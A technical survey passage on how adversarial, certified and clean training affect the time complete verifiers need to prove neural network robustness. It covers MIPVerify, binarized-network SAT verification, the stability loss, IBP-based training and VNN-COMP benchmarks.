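If the reasoning about margins and relaxation gaps is right, adversarial training should replace quick counterexamples with proofs, some of them slow. Testing this requires one verifier and several networks that differ only in their training. Few experiments come close to that, and their results conflict. In the broadest comparison, from 2025, many more runs were left unfinished on adversarially trained networks than on clean ones. But in experiments on networks with two-valued units, verification got faster as adversarial training got stronger. Older work with mixed-integer verifiers partly explains the conflict by showing how much the running time depends on what the verifier has to find.

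### Early measurements with mixed-integer verifiers

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) introduced MIPVerify in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. It ran two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex. MIPVerify first computes the range of every hidden unit, using interval arithmetic and, where that is not enough, linear programs. It then passes the remaining problem to a commercial solver. They ran it on all 10,000 MNIST test images at a radius of 0.1, using eight processor cores and a 1,200-second solver limit.

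Two of the four networks in the table share an architecture with two convolutional layers, a layer of 100 units and 4,804 ReLU units in total. One was certifiably trained with a linear-programming bound and the other was adversarially trained with PGD, both at radius 0.1. The other two networks are small and fully connected.

| Network | Training | ReLU units | Unstable, on average | Mean time | Undecided |
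|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Certified (linear bound) | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s | 0 |
| Convolutional | PGD | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s | 3.0% |
| Two layers of 200 | PGD | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s | 0 |
| One layer of 500 | Certified (semidefinite bound) | 500 | 298 | 312 s | 16.5% |

With the same layers, the PGD-trained network took 39 times as long. (The paper's text calls this two orders of magnitude.) At these rates, the full test set would take about ten hours for the first network and almost sixteen days for the PGD-trained one. The number of unstable units tracks verification time much better than the total number of units does. So does the number of wrong classes that the initial bounds rule out, which averaged 6.6 of the nine on the certifiably trained convolutional network and 3.1 on the PGD-trained one.

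The PGD-trained network fits the prediction only in part. Nearly all its runs did end in proofs, with 92.8 percent of the images proved robust, but the solver did not have to branch for at least half of the images. Only a minority took a long time. A tenth of the images needed more than 200 subproblems, and a hundredth needed more than 20,000. The 3 percent of runs that hit the time limit account for at least 36 seconds of the 136-second mean.

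Adversarial training doesn't always make a network slow to verify either, as the third row shows. But the training loss for both PGD-trained networks included a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which pushes many of them to zero, and zeros make verification easier. When Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80 percent of the first-layer weights and 25 percent of the output weights to zero in the network in the last row, the mean time dropped from 312 to 70 seconds and the test error rose only from 4.18 to 4.22 percent. Without such measures, verification can take far longer. On the adversarially trained network of Xiao and colleagues, a verifier of the same type, given an hour per image, proved only 19 percent of the images robust.

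The comparison includes no clean network, so it covers only the difference between adversarial and certified training and does not test the first half of the prediction. The absolute times are also outdated, because MIPVerify solves a linear program at every node of its search, whereas β-CROWN bounds a subproblem in under a millisecond.

### Any counterexample or the nearest one

*Attack-Guided Efficient Robustness Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) includes clean networks in its comparison. Its tool, Agrify, first runs a PGD attack to find a misclassified input near the image. The nearest adversarial input cannot be further away than this one, so Agrify computes the ranges of the hidden units only within that distance. This leaves fewer unstable units. Agrify then passes a mixed-integer program to a solver.

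The paper tests Agrify, MIPVerify and a third complete verifier, Venus, on the first 100 MNIST test images at a radius of 15/255, or about 0.06, with a limit of one hour per image. The first three networks in the table are apparently clean. The paper calls the fourth adversarially trained, but it was trained by minimising a semidefinite bound, which is certified training by the usual definition. This network appears to be the slow one in the last row of the previous table. The times are the published totals divided by the number of images.

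| Network | ReLU units | Counterexamples and proofs (Agrify) | Venus | MIPVerify | Agrify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, 2 × 24 | 48 | 96 and 3 | 0.5 s | 15 s | 2 s |
| Clean, 40 + 20 | 60 | 87 and 12 | 0.7 s | 23 s | 6 s |
| Clean, 2 × 512 | 1,024 | 83 and 15 | 50 s | 698 s | 250 s |
| Certified, 1 × 500 | 500 | 4 and 94 | 364 s | 372 s | 10 s |

The runs ended as predicted. Between 83 and 96 of the runs on the clean networks produced counterexamples, and 94 of those on the robust network produced proofs. Venus's times also fit the prediction, since it took seven times as long on the robust network as on a clean one with twice as many units. Four of its runs on the robust network were unsolved, and if each lasted the full hour, they account for about 40 percent of its time on that network.

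The order reverses with the other two verifiers. MIPVerify took nearly twice as long on the largest clean network as on the robust one, and Agrify took 24 times as long. This is likely because these two look for the nearest adversarial input, while Venus stops at any adversarial input within the radius. To show that a counterexample is the nearest, a verifier has to prove that the whole region closer to the image contains none. On a fragile image, it therefore has to complete a proof at the hardest possible radius, even though it could have stopped almost immediately at the first counterexample. Instances with counterexamples are thus quick to settle only if the verifier is allowed to stop at the first one it finds. Current verifiers are allowed to, and in one 2026 experiment attacks settled every instance that had a counterexample.

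Zhu and colleagues report that their method helps most on adversarially trained networks, with a speed-up of up to 69 times. Their evidence is the single network in the last row, where Agrify was about 35 times as fast as both other verifiers, the largest lead in their tables. Venus was the fastest on the three clean networks. By default, Agrify looks for counterexamples only in the class with the second-highest score, so part of its lead may come from checking fewer classes.

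### Binarized networks

*Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) provides the clearest counterevidence to the prediction. In a binarized network, every weight is −1, 0 or 1, and every hidden unit outputs 0 or 1 depending on whether a weighted sum reaches a threshold. The network has no ReLU units, so it has no unstable ones. The verifier translates the network and the property into a logical formula and passes it to a SAT solver. The solver searches over true-or-false choices, and after each contradiction it adds a constraint that rules out the same contradiction later. All the arithmetic is exact, so rounding errors cannot invalidate a proof.

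The experiment varies the training and testing radii separately. The small network has two convolutional layers and the large one has four. The table gives the solver's mean time per MNIST test image in milliseconds, with a limit of 120 seconds.

| Network and training radius | Test radius 0.1 | Test radius 0.2 | Test radius 0.3 | Certified accuracy at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, trained at 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 71.3 | 25% |
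| Small, trained at 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 66% |
| Large, trained at 0.1 | 2.5 | 12.9 | 126.9 | 40% |
| Large, trained at 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 78% |

At a test radius of 0.3, the small network trained at the larger radius was about 120 times faster to solve than the one trained at the smaller radius, although far more of its runs ended in proofs. For the large network the factor was 33. The networks trained at the smaller radius had mean solving times of 71 milliseconds (small) and 127 milliseconds (large). In each case, one timeout among the 10,000 images accounts for only about 12 milliseconds of the mean, so timeouts don't explain the difference. Building the formula takes about 15 milliseconds for the small network and 110 for the large one with both kinds of training, which reduces the advantage in total time to factors of six and two. On CIFAR-10, training at a larger radius also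 reduced solving time, but by much less. At a test radius of 8/255, training at 8/255 instead of 2/255 cut it from 2.5 to 1.4 milliseconds on the small network and from 14 to 9 on the large one.

Jia and Rinard compared clean with adversarially trained networks on 40 images, with a time limit of one hour. Verifying the large MNIST network took 0.66 seconds per image after clean training and 0.005 seconds after adversarial training. For the large CIFAR-10 network, the times were 1.4 and 0.009 seconds. Jia and Rinard appear to have used a smaller test radius for the clean networks (0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10) than for the adversarially trained ones (0.3 and 8/255). These networks take longer to verify at a larger radius, so equal radii would probably have widened the gap.

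Both pairs were trained with two added techniques to speed up verification, one that spreads zero weights evenly over the layers and one that keeps the units' thresholds low. Without the penalty on thresholds, 70 percent of the runs on the large MNIST network timed out after clean training and 65 percent after adversarial training. With an older method of setting weights to zero, the adversarially trained version was slower to verify, with 78 percent of runs timing out compared with 68 percent for the clean version. The large, consistent advantage of adversarial training thus appears only on networks that are already easy to verify.

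On the clean CIFAR-10 network that took 1.4 seconds, certified accuracy was zero and no run timed out, so every image was either misclassified or had a counterexample. Finding those counterexamples took more than a hundred times as long as reaching a result for the images on the adversarially trained network, where the verifier proved a fifth of them robust.

A possible explanation is that these networks are binarized. PGD follows the slope of the loss, but a unit that jumps from 0 to 1 has zero slope almost everywhere, so the attack has to use an artificial slope and misses many adversarial inputs. On the small MNIST network trained at 0.1 and tested at 0.3, PGD found no adversarial input for 71 percent of the images, but only 25 percent were truly robust. The SAT solver doesn't use slopes and has to search for a counterexample. The fragile images on a binarized network are therefore mostly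 in the slow class, where counterexamples exist but an attack doesn't find them. Adversarial training makes many of these images provably robust.

Jia and Rinard suggest that the proofs are so fast because a robust network reacts less to changes in its input, which lets the solver learn simpler rules about how the network's units depend on each other. They add that stronger adversarial training usually produces more zero weights. On the large MNIST network it produced fewer, 87 percent instead of 91, and verification still became 33 times faster, so zero weights can't be the whole explanation. Each network was trained only once, and nobody knows how much the times would vary between training runs.

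### The largest provable radius for each image

The broadest comparison on ReLU networks is *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, by Bosman, Berger and colleagues. Instead of using a fixed test radius, they search for each image's critical radius, the largest radius at which its predicted class provably cannot change. They run a binary search over a grid of radii up to 0.4, in steps of 0.002 for MNIST and 1/255 for the other datasets. At each radius tried, a complete verifier has an hour to return a proof or a counterexample. The search quickly narrows to the boundary between proofs and counterexamples, where the minimum margin is close to zero, so each network is tested at the radii where it is hardest to verify.

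Their results on twelve clean, fully connected MNIST networks show that clean networks are slow to verify at such radii. Running one query at a time, the search averaged 12.7 queries and 10,162 seconds of processor time per image, or about 800 seconds per query. The verifier, a branch-and-bound program, ran on a single processor core. At a radius of 0.1 or 0.3, an attack would have settled many of these images immediately, since few images stay robust that far out in most of the twelve networks. The slow queries are at smaller radii, as expected from the relaxation-gap argument.

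To compare training methods, Bosman and colleagues trained each architecture clean, with PGD, and with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single-step attack. The training radius was 0.2 for FGSM and 0.3 for PGD on MNIST, and 8/255 for both on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. They verified the fully connected MNIST networks with the same single-core verifier and all the others with α,β-CROWN on graphics processors. The table shows the percentage of images for which at least one query at the boundary ran out of time or memory before producing an answer.

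| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Test accuracy, clean | Test accuracy, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, least robust of the twelve | 5 | 31 | 35 | 76% | 80% |
| MNIST, most robust of the twelve | 19 | 36 | 31 | 94% | 78% |
| GTSRB, 6 layers of 256 | 25 | 66 | 67 | 80% | 61% |
| GTSRB, 7 layers of 1,024 | 63 | 76 | 85 | 79% | 67% |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 85 | 90 | 100 | 93% | 79% |

Adversarial training raised the share in every row. On the first network, the number of queries that timed out grew 69-fold with FGSM and 59-fold with PGD. On two convolutional MNIST networks, the share of images affected rose from 76 and 78 percent after clean training to between 98 and 100 percent after PGD training. One of these two networks was also trained with DiffAI. Bosman and colleagues group DiffAI with the adversarial methods, but it is certified training because it minimises a loss computed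 from bounds. The DiffAI version was quicker to verify than the clean one, with 73 percent of images affected and half the average distance between the largest proven and the smallest broken radius.

On CIFAR-10, the verifier often failed to finish any query for an image. For a seven-layer fully connected network, this happened on 30 percent of the images after clean training, 51 percent after FGSM training and 62 percent after PGD training. For a large convolutional network, the figures were 22, 54 and 47 percent. The queries included radii far larger than the training radius of 8/255, where an attack should succeed immediately, so many of these failures may be due to the 11 gigabytes of memory on each graphics card rather than long searches.

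These results support the prediction that the slowest runs take longer on adversarially trained networks, but the fixed grid exaggerates the difference. Suppose that queries time out between 80 and 110 percent of the critical radius, whatever the training. If an image has a critical radius of 0.006 on a clean network, this range runs from 0.0048 to 0.0066. It lies between the grid points 1/255 and 2/255, about 0.004 and 0.008, so the search runs no queries in it. If adversarial training raises the critical radius to 0.04, the range runs from 0.032 to 0.044 and contains three grid points. The second network would show more timeouts even though both are equally hard relative to their own radii. On MNIST the grid is finer and the critical radii of clean networks are larger, so the rise from 5 to 35 percent is better evidence than the figures for traffic signs.

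The newer verifier α,β-CROWN can handle networks that MIPVerify could not handle on ordinary processors. But even with an hour per query, it could not locate the boundary for most images on the adversarially trained traffic-sign networks.

### Changes to a few pixels

All these experiments let every pixel change by a small amount. An attacker may instead change a few pixels by any amount, and verification is then difficult because there are so many ways to choose the pixels. For five pixels in an MNIST image of 28 by 28, there are about 2.4 trillion. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) presents FocusBranch, a verifier designed for this problem, which applies branch and bound to the choice of pixels. Each subproblem consists of a set of pixels and a limit on how many changes may fall outside it. If the bounds for a subproblem are too loose, the verifier replaces the set with several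 smaller ones that together cover every case. For example, if two changes fall inside the set {1, 3, 7, 8}, the sets {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} are enough because they cover every pair of pixels. When no further split is possible, the verifier uses a mixed-integer solver.

When up to five pixels could change, FocusBranch proved 87.2 percent of the candidate instances on fully connected networks, in 75 seconds on average, and 85.9 percent on convolutional networks, in 151 seconds. The strongest earlier verifier proved 42.5 and 61.4 percent, respectively. These figures group the networks by architecture, so they don't show the effect of training. There is reason to expect an effect, because although the number of pixel choices is the same for every network, the verifier can settle more of them in one calculation when a network has larger margins and tighter bounds. Adversarial training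 against small changes to all pixels may not help, because it never exposes the network to a large change in a single pixel.

### Confounds in comparing training methods

The results for binarized and ReLU networks probably disagree in part because attacks work better on one type than on the other. The rest of the disagreement could come from how the comparisons were designed.

Verification at a given radius can be trivial for one network and hard for another. In the binarized experiment, the two small MNIST networks take equally long to verify at a radius of 0.1, but their times differ by a factor of about 120 at 0.3. Testing only at 0.1 would make it look as if the strength of adversarial training had no effect on solving time. On ReLU networks, the choice of radius can reverse which network takes longer to verify. Minimum margins come close to zero at smaller radii on a clean network than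 on an adversarially trained one, so the clean network should take longer at small radii and less time at large radii.

The mean time can also rise when a larger share of the images is robust, even if no proof becomes harder. Tjeng et al. and Zhu et al. report how many runs ended in proofs and how many in counterexamples, but none of the experiments above gives separate times for the two.

Accuracy affects comparisons of verification time because robustness is usually checked only on images that the network classifies correctly. In Bosman and colleagues' comparison, PGD training lowered the more robust MNIST network's accuracy from 94 to 78 percent, so about one image in six dropped out of the test. The lost images are probably not a random sample, because a slight loss of accuracy is enough to remove an image that the network barely classifies correctly. If the remaining images are classified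 by larger margins, they are easier to verify at a fixed radius, and the adversarially trained network appears faster to verify than it would on the full set. FGSM training raised the other MNIST network's accuracy from 76 to 91 percent, adding images to the test.

The training recipes also differ in ways other than the attack. Tjeng and colleagues added a penalty on the weights, and their experiment with zeroed weights shows that sparsity alone can cut verification time to less than a quarter. Jia and Rinard's two additions to training changed the time by factors of up to several hundred thousand, far more than adversarial training did. A difference in verification time between two published networks may therefore come from a penalty that only one recipe included.

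### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair experiment would train one architecture on the same data with the same penalties and vary only whether the examples are perturbed and by how much. It would repeat each training run several times, because a difference between single networks could be due to chance. It would use the same verifier, hardware, memory and time limit for every network, and the verifier would run an attack first and stop at the first counterexample. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy, so the networks can't always be matched on it, but the experiment can be limited to images that every network classifies correctly.

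The remaining choice is the radius, which depends on the purpose of the comparison. Using the same radius for all networks measures how long it takes to check a given safety requirement. Setting the radius relative to each image's critical radius on each network shows whether adversarial training makes proofs inherently harder. Suppose an image has a critical radius of 0.02 on the clean network and 0.15 on the adversarially trained one. At a fixed radius of 0.1, the verifier looks for a counterexample on the clean network and a proof on the adversarially trained one. At 90 percent of the critical radius (0.018 and 0.135), it looks for a proof on both, so the two times can be compared directly.

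The comparison should then plot times for proofs and counterexamples as separate curves, count timeouts separately, and report the number of unstable units and the initial relaxation gap for each image. If adversarial training slows proofs because it leaves more units unstable at the relevant radii, the extra time should disappear when images with similar gaps and margins are compared. A search like that of Bosman and colleagues already produces most of the necessary runs, because it brackets the critical radius of every image it can resolve. It would also need a grid of radii that scales with each image's critical radius, so that robust images don't produce more hard queries than fragile ones.

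## Experiments that train networks to be easier to verify

Xiao and colleagues ran an experiment on the weight penalties that complicate comparisons between training methods. They began with plain adversarial training on MNIST at a radius of 0.1 and added one measure after another to make the network easier to verify, keeping the same layers, attack and verifier. The network starts with 4,804 ReLU units, like the convolutional networks of Tjeng and colleagues, and the verifier is a later version of MIPVerify.

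### Fewer weights and fewer units

L1 regularisation, which Tjeng and colleagues also used, penalises the sum of the absolute values of all weights. Weight pruning then sets every weight smaller than 0.001 in magnitude to zero. ReLU pruning fixes the behaviour of units that rarely switch. If fewer than 10 percent of the training images turn a unit on, its output becomes zero for every input, and if fewer than 10 percent turn it off, it passes its input on unchanged. The last row of the table adds the stability loss, a penalty on unstable units.

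| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Unstable units | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Mean solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial only | 99.17% | 1,518 | 19% | 77% | 2,970 s |
| + L1 regularisation | 99.00% | 505 | 82% | 14% | 22 s |
| + weight pruning | 98.99% | 503 | 89% | 6% | 12 s |
| + ReLU pruning | 98.94% | 278 | 92% | 3% | 6 s |
| + stability loss | 98.68% | 101 | 94% | 0.05% | 0.5 s |

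The verifier ran on 100 images in the first row, with a limit of one hour each, and on all 10,000 in the other rows, with a limit of two minutes each. Timeouts account for about 2,770 of the first row's average of 2,970 seconds per image, but the 23 images that the verifier settled still took about 860 seconds each on average. With L1 regularisation, it settled 86 percent of the images within two minutes, in about 6 seconds each. L1 regularisation therefore made verification much faster, even allowing for the unequal time limits.

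Weight pruning barely changed the number of unstable units, from 505 to 503, but more than halved the timeouts, so the number of subproblems only partly explains the timeouts. Every zero weight also removes a term from the linear programs that this verifier solves, so each program takes less time. Setup time, which includes computing the range of every hidden unit, fell from 79 to 19 seconds per image. Weight pruning would probably help a verifier such as β-CROWN less, because it multiplies whole matrices on a graphics processor, where scattered zeros save little work. ReLU pruning reduces the search by removing unstable units. It removed almost half of them and lowered accuracy by 0.05 points.

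Adversarial training already favours small weights. If a network is a single linear function with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the worst perturbation of radius ε changes its output by

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …),

so training against that perturbation amounts to L1 regularisation. Xiao and colleagues also observed many sparse layers in adversarially trained ReLU networks. The effect was evidently too weak on its own, since 1,518 units remained unstable in the first network.

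### A penalty on unstable units

The stability loss acts on unstable units directly. For a unit whose computed input range runs from l to u, it adds

−tanh(1 + ul)

to the training loss, multiplied by a small weight. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1 and is zero at zero. The product ul is positive for a stable unit and negative for an unstable one. A range from 1 to 3 gives a penalty of almost −1, a range from −0.5 to 0.5 gives −0.64, and a range from −2 to 2 gives almost +1. Simply counting the unstable units would not work as a penalty, because the count changes in jumps and gives gradient descent no direction to follow.

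Training requires l and u for every unit at every step, so the program computes them with interval arithmetic. The resulting ranges may be too wide but are never too narrow, so the penalty reaches every truly unstable unit and some stable ones. Xiao and colleagues reduce the error by tracking units that are always on. Suppose an input x between 0 and 1 feeds two units that compute x + 2 and 2 − x. Their sum is always 4, but plain intervals put it between 3 and 5. Since both units are always on, the improved method can add their formulas, and x cancels. In the third layer of the MNIST networks, plain intervals overestimated the number of unstable units by up to 129 percent, and the improved method by up to 37 percent.

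The experimenters trained networks that differed only in the weight of the penalty. The network trained with a weight of 0.0005 had 16 percent as many unstable units as the one trained with a weight of zero, and the verifier was 65 times faster on it. Its accuracy on clean images was one percentage point lower. For their main comparison, the experimenters chose smaller weights on MNIST. Both networks in each row of that comparison also have L1 regularisation and both kinds of pruning.

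| Dataset and radius | Clean accuracy, without and with the penalty | Unstable units | Mean solving time | Mean time including set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.9%, 98.7% | 278, 101 | 6.4 s, 0.5 s | 16.0 s, 5.5 s |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 98.4%, 98.1% | 198, 108 | 9.4 s, 1.1 s | 16.6 s, 5.6 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.8%, 97.3% | 161, 102 | 11.8 s, 2.8 s | 16.9 s, 7.1 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.6%, 61.1% | 360, 234 | 21.8 s, 13.5 s | 88.2 s, 66.1 s |
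| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.7%, 40.5% | 666, 54 | 82.9 s, 22.3 s | 156.2 s, 61.2 s |

The paper's reported speed-up of 4 to 13 times on MNIST covers only the solving stage. With set-up time included, the speed-up is 2.4 to 3 times on MNIST and 1.3 to 2.6 times on CIFAR-10. On a larger MNIST network trained at radius 0.1, solving took 0.27 seconds per image and set-up took 157 seconds. Newer verifiers compute the ranges of values that hidden units can take much faster, so the time saved in solving may matter more for them than it did in 2018.

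The penalty sped up verification without making the MNIST networks less robust. At a radius of 0.1, their accuracy under a PGD attack was 95.1 percent both with and without the penalty.

However, the number of unstable units does not fully predict solving time. The networks trained with the penalty at radii of 0.1 and 0.3 both have about 101 unstable units, but solving takes almost six times as long at 0.3. This fits the earlier reasoning about how the radius affects margins and relaxation gaps. Xiao and colleagues also mention that some problems with few unstable units took a long time, but they do not establish why.

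### Making stable units unstable

ReLUSplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, makes networks harder to verify. Given a network and a property, it makes stable units unstable without changing what the network computes. Ladner and colleagues report that it is meant to turn benchmarks that have become too easy into harder ones.

A simple identity shows why this is possible. For any numbers z and t,

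z = t + max(z − t, 0) − max(t − z, 0).

Suppose the input z of a ReLU unit lies between 1 and 3. The unit is always on, so its output is exactly z. With t = 2, the identity replaces this output with two units whose inputs, z − 2 and 2 − z, both range from −1 to 1, so both are unstable. (Applying another ReLU to the result keeps the network unchanged for inputs outside the region.) The best linear bounds on the result are now z − 0.5 and z + 0.5, and the verifier has to split at z = 2 to recover the exact value. If 20 such results feed into the margin with a weight of 1, the relaxation gap can grow by 10, as much as in the earlier example with 20 pairs of units, even though the margin stays the same for every input.

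The international competition for neural network verifiers has used ReLUSplitter to build a benchmark by rewriting networks from older instances, including ones for aircraft collision avoidance and image classification. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the benchmark's networks as having 13,000 to 625,000 parameters. In 2026 the benchmark had 120 instances. The time limit for the rewritten networks was three times that for the originals.

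| Verifier | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 96 | 24 |
| Vibecheck | 96 | 24 |
| ACT | 90 | 18 |
| NeuralSAT | 84 | 24 |
| PyRAT | 70 | 24 |
| Bright | 58 | 24 |
| NNV | 51 | 6 |
| SuperSimple | 28 | 24 |
| n2v | 9 | 24 |

These counts combine original and rewritten networks, so they do not measure how much each verifier slowed down. The benchmark has 20 properties and 104 networks, which fits 20 original instances with five rewritten versions of each. If so, a verifier unaffected by the rewriting would prove a property on all six versions or on none, and its number of proofs would be a multiple of six. The counts for PyRAT, Bright, NNV, SuperSimple and n2v are not multiples of six, so on this reading each of them must have proved some property on one version of a network and failed on another version that computes the same function.

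SuperSimple is the most informative case because it never splits. Konstantin Kaulen wrote it as a minimal baseline that runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then CROWN with optimised slopes, and then stops. When it proves one version and not another, the likely reason is looser bounds, because it has no search that could have taken longer. It still found all 24 counterexamples, as expected, because an attack uses only the function's values and gradients, which rewriting the network doesn't change. The two strongest verifiers, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, solved every instance within the time limits.

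Together, the two experiments are stronger evidence that unstable units make verification harder than either is alone. Training with the stability loss changes the weights, so it may change the margins as well as the number of unstable units. ReLUSplitter rewrites a network without changing any margin or counterexample, so if a verifier does worse on the rewritten network, robustness can't be the reason. However, the rewritten network also has more units, so each subproblem takes longer to bound. A control with the same number of added units, all stable, would separate the effect of the extra units from the effect of instability.

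Verification time depends on a network's weights and layers, so two networks that give the same output on every input may take very different amounts of time to verify. Adversarially trained networks may be slow to verify because of the particular weights that training produces, and a network with different weights could be just as robust and much faster to verify.

### Training on computed bounds

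The stability loss tightens the bounds indirectly, by reducing the number of unstable units, whereas certified training includes the bounds in the loss. This was computationally demanding at first, because tight bounds required solving an optimisation problem for every training image at every step. *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* (Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues, 2018) avoids solving these problems by training a second network to predict the solutions.

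The quantity to bound is the largest amount by which a wrong class can beat the correct one. If xₖ is the list of values entering layer k and hₖ is the function that the layer computes, then xₖ₊₁ = hₖ(xₖ). The method drops these equations, lets the values of each layer vary freely within their intervals, and adds a term

λₖ · (xₖ₊₁ − hₖ(xₖ))

for every layer, where λₖ is a list of multipliers. When the values come from an actual run of the network, all these terms are zero. The maximum over the freely varying values is therefore at least as large as the true worst case, whatever the multipliers are. It also breaks up into a separate small problem for each layer, which a formula can solve. As in β-CROWN, poor multipliers loosen the bound but never invalidate it.

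The second network can therefore make mistakes without invalidating a proof. It reads the activations of the classifier and outputs the multipliers in a single forward pass. Training minimises

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × a penalty that grows with the bound,

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. Both networks learn at the same time. The second learns to produce tighter bounds, and the classifier learns weights for which the bound is small.

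Xiao and colleagues compare their results with the best published network trained with this method. On CIFAR-10, at a radius just under 8/255, the network of Dvijotham and colleagues classified 48.6 percent of clean images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 26.7 percent. The network trained with the stability loss reached 40.5 and 20.3 percent at 8/255. The bound-trained network did better on both measures, and its proofs came from a relaxation without branch and bound. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, the two methods were within about a percentage point of each other. The networks may differ in size, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

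IBP needs neither multipliers nor a second network. If the inputs to a layer have intervals of certain widths, the width of each weighted sum is

|w₁| × width₁ + |w₂| × width₂ + …

If two inputs have intervals of width 0.2 and weights of 0.5 and −2, the interval for their weighted sum has width 0.5 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.5. To keep the final interval narrow, interval bound propagation (IBP) training therefore needs small absolute weights throughout the network, which L1 regularisation also encourages. Narrow intervals are less likely to contain zero, so more units are stable, which the stability loss also encourages. Xiao and colleagues note that Gowal and colleagues soon combined IBP training with a mixed-integer verifier to obtain provably robust networks.

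A network trained on one kind of bound is not necessarily easy to verify with another. Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks on a semidefinite bound, and Wong and Kolter used one based on linear programming. When Raghunathan and colleagues applied each bound to a network trained on the other, they could prove less than 10 percent of the images robust. The same mismatch may slow complete verifiers. MIPVerify relies on linear programs, so this could explain why it was so much slower on the small network trained with a semidefinite bound than on the larger one trained with a linear bound.

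### Training with branch and bound in mind

A complete verifier adds little if a single bounding pass settles nearly every image. In *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022) observe that networks trained directly on bounds usually gain little from verification that is more accurate than those bounds. Their method, IBP-R, is instead meant to produce networks that branch and bound can verify in a reasonable time. They hope that constraining the weights less will reduce accuracy less.

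IBP-R runs its training attack over a region at least 1.6 times as wide as the radius to be verified, so that the network is robust with some margin to spare. It also adds a penalty of

½ × |l| × u

for every unstable unit, with l and u from interval bounds. This is the area of the triangle that encloses the unit in the standard relaxation. The penalty keeps growing as a unit's range widens. The stability loss levels off instead, so a unit with a range from −4 to 4 receives almost no push towards stability from it. The triangle penalty is also zero for stable units, which the stability loss continues to push away from zero. IBP-R includes L1 regularisation as well.

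The method drops the triangle penalty for any training image on which the attack succeeds, because tight bounds only help with proofs and an image with a counterexample can't be proved robust.

On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, IBP-R networks classified 78.2 percent of clean images correctly, on average. Accuracy under attack was 66.4 percent and certified accuracy was 62.0 percent, so at most about 4 percent of images remained undecided. The verifier computed bounds with β-CROWN and had a limit of 1,800 seconds per image, but it stopped early on images that seemed likely to time out. Training took less than a third as long as with COLT, an earlier method that runs attacks inside the network layer by layer. At 8/255, IBP-R was competitive with COLT in about half the training time.

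### One architecture trained in three ways

The CORA benchmark in the same competition comes close to a controlled comparison between clean training and training on bounds. Its designers, at the Technical University of Munich, used a network with seven layers of 250 ReLU units and three datasets, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They trained the network separately on each dataset with clean training, IBP and set-based training, a method from Koller and colleagues. They wanted to encourage fast verification, since a single instance can take several days.

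Set-based training passes a zonotope through the network instead of a box. A zonotope consists of a centre plus several directions, each multiplied by a coefficient between −1 and 1. Two units can share a coefficient, which records that they depend on the same input. In the example with x + 2 and 2 − x, the units become 2.5 + 0.5e and 1.5 − 0.5e, where e is the shared coefficient, so their sum is exactly 4. The enclosure of the network's outputs can therefore be tighter than the one IBP computes, but each training step takes more computation.

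The benchmark allows an average of 30 seconds for each of its 180 instances. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved the most in 2026, with 152 each: 127 by counterexample and 25 by proof. The remaining 28 were undecided when time ran out. SuperSimple solved 147 without splitting, so branch and bound added about five instances. Nearly every run therefore either ended in an attack or a bounding pass or needed more than half a minute.

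Because most results are counterexamples, the scores mostly reflect how well each verifier finds them. NNV found 104 counterexamples and no proofs, and scored 68 out of 100. Another verifier, nnenum, produced 21 proofs and one counterexample, and scored 14.5.

The published totals do not separate the three training methods. If each method accounts for 60 instances, at most 60 of the 127 counterexamples can come from the clean networks. At least 67 of the 120 instances on networks trained with IBP or set-based training must then have had counterexamples, which means the networks were not robust in more than half of those instances. With only 25 proofs spread over nine networks, the benchmark provides little evidence of how much training on bounds speeds up a proof. Smaller radii on the same networks would make it far more informative.

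### Accuracy lost and time saved

Whether a more accurate network is preferable to one that takes less time to verify depends on the size of the differences in accuracy and verification time. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, the stability loss reduced the time to verify all 10,000 test images one after another from about 45 hours to 15. The network classified 26 fewer images correctly, but 275 more were proved robust, which makes the loss worth using for anyone who needs proofs.

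| Training on CIFAR-10 | Radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, L1 and pruning | 2/255 | 64.6% | 51.6% | 45.5% |
| The same with stability loss | 2/255 | 61.1% | 49.9% | 45.9% |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 78.2% | 66.4% | 62.0% |
| Adversarial, L1 and pruning | 8/255 | 50.7% | 31.3% | 7.1% |
| The same with stability loss | 8/255 | 40.5% | 26.8% | 20.3% |
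| Predictor and verifier networks | 7.65/255 | 48.6% | 32.7% | 26.7% |

The trade-off is much worse on CIFAR-10. At 2/255, the stability loss lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 points and raised certified accuracy by only 0.4 points. At 8/255, it almost tripled certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy by ten points. The true robust accuracy with the stability loss is at most 22.7 percent, because the verifier found counterexamples or misclassifications for all the other images. Without it, the true figure is between 7.1 and 31.3 percent. The original network may well have been more robust, with most of its robust images left unverified at the two-minute limit. A faster verifier could settle this without retraining.

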